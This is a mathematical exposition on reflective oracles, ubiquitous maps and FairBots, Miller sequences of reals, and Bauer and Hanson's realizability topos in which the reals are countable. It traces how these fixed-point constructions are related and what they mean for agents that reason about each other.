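Garrabrant proposed a stronger property that provides this. A continuous map f from X to Y is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map g from X to Y, there is a point x with f(x) = g(x). The ubiquitous converse Lawvere problem asks whether some space X has a ubiquitous map to [0, 1]^X.

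To interpret this in terms of agents, consider a rule e that assigns a policy e(a) to each agent a. If f is ubiquitous, every continuous rule has at least one agent that follows the policy assigned to it, so that f(a) = e(a). A rule that assigns everyone the same policy gives ordinary richness. The rule

e(a)(b) = f(b)(a)

gives a FairBot, since an agent with f(a) = e(a) treats every b exactly as b treats it. The proof-based FairBot does not always manage this, because it defects whenever it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Garrabrant notes that a FairBot may not need the full strength of ubiquity.

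Eisenstat proved the corresponding property for the same table f. Let e be an O-computable rule, and let s(i) be a machine that carries out the policy e(i). By Kleene's recursion theorem, some machine i behaves exactly like s(i). This machine halts with probability 1, so τ does not change its output probabilities, and f(i) = e(i).

If a FairBot a plays against itself, the rule requires only that f(a)(a) = f(a)(a), and the oracle selects the value. In Scott's spaces, the FairBot that simulates its opponent gave no answer here.

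Garrabrant had already suggested that reflective oracles might have all the benefits of a ubiquitous space except the simplicity of not dealing with computability. Eisenstat left the topological questions open but considered the computable version just as satisfying for studying agents that reason about each other.

### A circular proof of Brouwer's theorem

Garrabrant had hoped to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem from Lawvere's. Eisenstat's table makes this derivation possible for every dimension m. Let h be a continuous map from the cube [0, 1]ᵐ to itself.

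1. Record, for each box with rational corners, which rational intervals contain the values of each coordinate of h on that box. An oracle with this record makes h computable.
2. Construct a reflective oracle for machines that can also consult this record.
3. Let an agent be a list of m machines, so that its output is a point of the cube. Let F be the table of these agents' outputs.
4. Consider the policy g(n) = h(F(n)(n)). Each of its coordinates is computable with the new oracle, so some machine carries it out. Together, these m machines form an agent a with F(a) = g.
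5. Then g(a) = h(F(a)(a)) = h(g(a)), so g(a) is a fixed point of h.

In step 4, a machine must apply h to probabilities it can access only through the oracle's answers, some of which may be random. Eisenstat therefore calls h computable only if the output probabilities are the same for every set of answers that fits the point.

The proof is circular because step 2 uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. It still shows how the two kinds of fixed-point theorem can be used together. Kakutani's theorem provides the oracle, and the diagonal argument then finds a fixed point of any particular h. In the comments, Eisenstat mentions a similar interplay in logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

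### Miller's sequences

Thirteen years earlier, in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions*, Miller (2004) had constructed a sequence of real numbers with a similar property to answer a question from Pour-El and Lempp. They had asked whether every continuous function on [0, 1] has a simplest description, one that a program can compute from any other description of the function. Miller proved that some functions have none.

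Miller worked with sequences because they can carry the same information as continuous functions. A sequence a of numbers in [0, 1] defines a function that equals a(n)/2ⁿ at 1/2ⁿ, equals 0 at 0, and is linear between neighboring points. One can compute the sequence and the function from each other.

A program needs a representation of the sequence, such as an oracle that lists the binary digits of every term. One sequence can have many representations, because numbers such as 1/2 have two binary expansions. A program computes a real number x from a sequence if it can approximate x to any precision given any representation of the sequence. The approximations may differ between representations, but they must converge to the same x.

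A Miller sequence μ contains every number in [0, 1] that a program can compute from μ. Miller's construction also makes the number of the program give the position in the sequence, so that

if program n computes x from μ, then μ(n) = x.

A program that ignores its oracle also counts, so μ contains every computable number in [0, 1]. Infinitely many programs compute 1/2, so 1/2 appears infinitely often, and μ has uncountably many representations.

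Without the requirement to work with every representation, no such sequence could exist. Cantor's first proof that the real numbers are uncountable, from 1874, explains why. Given a sequence a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, start with the interval [0, 1]. If a₀ is above 2/5, keep the left fifth, [0, 1/5]. If a₀ is below 3/5, keep the right fifth, [4/5, 1]. If both conditions hold, either choice will do. The new interval does not contain a₀. Repeating this inside each new interval with a₁, a₂ and so on gives a number that is not in the sequence.

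A program given a single representation of the sequence can do this, using the first binary digit of a₀ to make the first choice. If the digit is 1, a₀ is at least 1/2 and the program goes left. If it is 0, a₀ is at most 1/2 and the program goes right. But if a₀ is exactly 1/2, the program goes left when the representation contains 0.1000… and right when it contains 0.0111…. The resulting number is at most 1/5 in the first case and at least 4/5 in the second. The program therefore does not compute a single number from the sequence, so a Miller sequence does not have to include its results.

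### Why Miller sequences exist

The existence proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. Bauer and Hanson present it in three steps, for an arbitrary sequence a:

1. Run program n with a representation α of a. Its approximations narrow [0, 1] to an interval, as in the interval domain. If it computes x, the interval is [x, x].
2. Let J(n, a) be the smallest interval that contains the results for all representations of a.
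3. Let F(a) be the set of all sequences b such that b(n) is in J(n, a) for every n.

Any sequence μ that belongs to F(μ) is a Miller sequence. If program n computes x from μ, every representation gives [x, x], so J(n, μ) = [x, x] and μ(n) = x.

We can find such a μ by applying the extension of Kakutani's theorem to the Hilbert cube, the space of all infinite sequences of numbers in [0, 1]. Each F(a) must be non-empty and convex, and this holds because F(a) is a product of intervals. Step 2 ensures convexity by filling the gaps between a program's results. If a program gives 0.1 with some representations and 0.9 with others, J(n, a) is [0.1, 0.9].

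F must also have a closed graph. Suppose the sequences a₁, a₂, … converge to a, and choose a representation of each. The space of infinite strings of 0s and 1s is compact, so a subsequence of these representations converges to a representation of a. At any stage, the program has read only finitely many digits, so its intervals along the subsequence eventually agree with its interval for the limit. A limit of possible results for a₁, a₂, … is therefore a possible result for a.

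Two programs that use their own indices show how the fixed point handles contrarians. Program k outputs 1 − μ(k), which it can compute from any representation of μ(k). So μ(k) = 1 − μ(k), and μ(k) = 1/2. Program d reads the first binary digit of μ(d) and outputs 0 if it is 1, and 1 if it is 0. If μ(d) were above 1/2, d would always output 0, so μ(d) would be 0. If μ(d) were below 1/2, d would always output 1, so μ(d) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so μ(d) must also be 1/2. But 1/2 has two binary expansions, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, so d's output depends on which one it reads, and d does not compute a number.

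No Miller sequence has a computable representation, but some have limit-computable ones. Miller's results imply that an oracle can compute a representation of a Miller sequence exactly when it can find an infinite path through every infinite computable tree of 0s and 1s. A halting oracle can do this.

### A topos with countable real numbers

Miller's sequence lists only the reals that programs can compute from it. Bauer and Hanson construct a topos in which these are all the real numbers in [0, 1]. They use realizability, which Kleene introduced in 1945. In this approach, a statement is true if some program, called a realizer, provides evidence for it. A realizer for a real number x returns a rational number within 1/2ᵏ of x for any given k. A realizer for "for every x there is a y" turns a realizer for x into one for a suitable y.

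Bauer and Hanson (2026), in *Topology in the topos of countable reals*, explain why two simpler ways to make the reals countable fail. The first is to use the effective topos, where everything is computable. The reals are still uncountable inside that topos because no program can list all the computable reals, even though there are only countably many of them. The second is to give every program the same oracle and hope that the oracle lists all the reals computable from it. Every topos of this kind satisfies countable choice, the principle that if each natural number n has a suitable y, some function picks one for every n. Cantor's 1874 proof that the reals are uncountable then works, because a function can choose between the two options at each step where both are allowed.

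Bauer and Hanson introduced parameterized realizability, which uses a set of oracles. Their oracles are all the representations of a Miller sequence μ, and a program is a realizer only if it works with every one of them. As before, Cantor's argument doesn't produce a new real, because its program may compute different numbers with different representations and so is not a realizer for any of those numbers.

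The proof that [0, 1] is countable is then short. If program number r realizes x, it computes x from μ, so μ(r) = x, which means that r is a position of x in the sequence. So a program that returns its input unchanged realizes the statement that every x in [0, 1] appears in μ.

The natural numbers also map onto the policies. Let p be a policy, and let program m be its realizer, so that m turns each number n into a realizer for p(n). Let ℓ(m, n) be the number of the program that first runs m on n and then runs the resulting program. This program computes p(n) with every representation of μ, so μ(ℓ(m, n)) = p(n). Define

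f(m)(n) = μ(ℓ(m, n))

Every policy p is a row of this table. The policies form the Hilbert cube [0, 1]^ℕ, so f maps the set of natural numbers ℕ onto this cube. This is the premise of Lawvere's theorem with X = ℕ and Y = [0, 1], and in this topos ℕ has the converse Lawvere property.

Calculating ℓ(m, n) requires no oracle, because it only involves writing a program. Every policy therefore has the form μ(g(n)), where g is an ordinary computable function and μ contains all the uncomputable information.

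The result depends on the set of outputs:

| Outputs Y | Does ℕ map onto Y^ℕ? | Self-map of Y without a fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | No | Swap 0 and 1 |
| Circle | No | Half-turn |
| All real numbers | No | Add 1 |
| [0, 1] | Yes | None |
| [0, 1]ⁿ | Yes | None |

All five sets are countable in the topos, but for the first three, Lawvere's theorem still rules out having an agent for every policy. So the construction meets Garrabrant's requirement that a correct answer not work equally well for a circle. The existence proof for Miller sequences fails on a circle at step 2, because two equally short arcs connect opposite points and there is no continuous way to choose between them.

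In the topos, Lawvere's theorem immediately shows that every map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Bauer and Hanson extend this to cubes of every finite dimension and to the Hilbert cube, so Brouwer's theorem holds there for all maps, without assuming continuity. They find it "ironic or fascinating" that they needed Kakutani's theorem to construct the topos. Their argument would be as circular as Eisenstat's if it were used to prove Brouwer's theorem outside the topos.

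The topos also satisfies the ubiquitous version of the property. Since [0, 1]^ℕ is isomorphic to the space of sequences of policies, there is a map E from ℕ onto that space. Let agent n have the policy f(n) = E(n)(n). Any rule e that assigns a policy to each agent is a sequence of policies, so e = E(a) for some a. Then f(a) = E(a)(a) = e(a), so agent a has the policy that the rule assigns to it. The topos therefore contains a FairBot too.

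### What the topos gives up

The topos violates the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. For example, one cannot always decide whether two real numbers are equal, or whether an infinite string of 0s and 1s contains a 1. Reasoning about agents in the topos therefore cannot use proofs by contradiction that rely on excluded middle.

Some comparisons are still possible. Every real number x is at least 0 or at most 0. To prove this, Bauer and Hanson take a fixed point y of the map t_s from the previous section, which adds x to its input and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Its only fixed point is 0 if x is negative and 1 if x is positive. So if y > 1/3, x cannot be negative, and if y < 2/3, x cannot be positive. Since y is always greater than 1/3 or less than 2/3, at least one of these conclusions holds. An agent can therefore choose, from two actions, one that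 is at least as good as the other, even if their expected utilities are equal. Agents with a reflective oracle can do the same.

Countable choice also fails, as the game Matching Pennies shows. Suppose our agent wins if the coins differ, and let c(n) = f(n)(n) be the probability that agent n plays heads on observing itself. For every n, either c(n) is at least 1/2 and tails is a best reply, or c(n) is at most 1/2 and heads is. Countable choice would combine these replies into a deterministic policy g, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Some agent a would have this policy, so c(a) would equal g(a). If g(a) = 1, agent a is certain to play heads, so the best reply is tails and g(a) should be 0. A symmetric argument rules out g(a) = 0. Therefore, no deterministic policy gives a best reply to every agent.

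Agents with continuous policies cannot play Matching Pennies perfectly, but agents in this topos can, by randomizing. For each n, let h(n) be the number of a program that reads the first digit of c(n), outputs 0 if the digit is 1, and outputs 1 if it is 0. The agent plays heads with probability μ(h(n)). If c(n) is above 1/2, that probability is 0, and if c(n) is below 1/2, it is 1. If c(n) is exactly 1/2, μ supplies some probability, and every reply is equally good.

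This policy depends on the agents' numbers, so it may treat two agents differently even if each plays heads with probability 1/2. A policy that depended only on the probability c(n) would have to jump at 1/2. Bauer and Hanson prove that in their topos no map from the reals to the reals has a jump, but they do not know whether all such maps are continuous.

Since μ lists every number in [0, 1], we can cover all of [0, 1] by putting a small interval around each term, with a total length as small as we like, such as 0.01. So a uniform distribution on [0, 1] cannot satisfy the usual rule that the probability of a countable union is at most the sum of the probabilities. This does not affect an agent that is unsure which other agent it faces, because it can give each natural number a weight and average its replies.

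Agents in the topos can act on exact probabilities. In the December 2026 version, Bauer and Hanson prove that every number in [0, 1] has a binary expansion in the topos. To play 1 with the required probability, an agent can toss coins, treat the results as the binary digits of a random number, and compare them with the expansion of that probability. Bauer and Hanson found the proof with the help of the AI system Claude. The proof corrects their July 2026 slides, which implied that some real numbers in the topos have no binary expansion.

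### How the two constructions are related

No source appears to have connected Eisenstat's and Miller's constructions as of December 2026. Eisenstat does not cite Miller, and Bauer and Hanson do not cite reflective oracles, Eisenstat or Garrabrant. Both constructions use an extension of Kakutani's theorem to products of countably many copies of [0, 1], and in both, the fixed point selects an exact number from an interval that a computation leaves undecided. When a program's output depends on a borderline comparison, a reflective oracle answers randomly, so the program is an agent with a randomized policy. In Miller's setting, however, such a program fails to compute a number, although μ still has an entry at its position.

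One can nevertheless turn each object into the other. To get a reflective oracle from a Miller sequence μ, we start from the existence proof for reflective oracles, which gives each machine M a number v(M), calculated by a simple rule from the numbers for other machines and the oracle's answer probabilities. For each M, we write a program that reads the necessary entries of μ and applies this rule. For each query (M, p), we write a program that approximates v(M) and outputs 1 if it finds that v(M) > p and 0 if it finds that v(M) < p. Kleene's recursion theorem lets these programs refer to each other's positions in μ.

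Because μ is a Miller sequence, the entries for these programs satisfy all the rules at once. If v(M) equals p, the program for the query may never produce an output. Its entry in μ can then be any number in [0, 1], as the definition of a reflective oracle allows. So every Miller sequence contains the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle.

In the other direction, we start with a reflective oracle O. For each program n, we build a machine Mₙ and let μ(n) be the probability that τ(Mₙ) outputs 1. Mₙ runs program n with a representation of μ as input. When the program reads a digit of μ(k), Mₙ finds it by binary search, querying O about τ(Mₖ) and storing the answers. If μ(k) is 1/2, the random first answer determines which of the two expansions the program reads. Mₙ then tosses coins to output 1 with probability equal to the number the program computes. If program n computes x from every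 representation of μ, Mₙ outputs 1 with probability x, so μ(n) = x and μ is a Miller sequence.

These translations also help with a problem that Eisenstat left for future work. Eisenstat wanted a cartesian closed category in which the maps are the O-computable ones and [0, 1]^ℕ is a proper function space, and expected that something like the effective topos would work. Bauer and Hanson's topos is cartesian closed, and if O is the reflective oracle inside μ, every O-computable policy is a map from ℕ to [0, 1] in the topos. The topos only partly achieves what Eisenstat wanted, because μ has entries that do not come from O and the topos may therefore contain other policies too.

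For most work on agents, reflective oracles are easier to use. The agents are ordinary machines with one extra instruction, their randomness has its usual meaning, and we can reason about them with classical logic. The results on learning and Nash equilibria also use this setting. The topos is more useful for general arguments about spaces of agents. Agents, policies and rules that assign policies to agents are all objects in it, and any proof that avoids excluded middle and choice applies to them automatically. With reflective oracles, we have to check at each step that a machine can carry out the construction.

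Garrabrant originally wanted similar agents to have similar policies, and neither construction achieves this. Both also need a shared source of uncomputable information. The choice of Miller sequence, like the choice of reflective oracle, determines what agents do when several outcomes are consistent.
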